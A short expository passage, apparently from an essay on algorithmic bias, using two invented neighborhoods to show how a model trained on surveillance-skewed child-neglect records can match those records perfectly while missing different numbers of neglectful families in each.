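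Biased records also make it hard to know where a model is unreliable. The model predicts the records perfectly in both invented neighborhoods, so checking it against those records would give no reason to suppress anything. Yet it misses 12 of the 20 neglectful families in neighborhood A and only 4 in B. Finding that error would require evidence of neglect that doesn't depend on who was already under surveillance.
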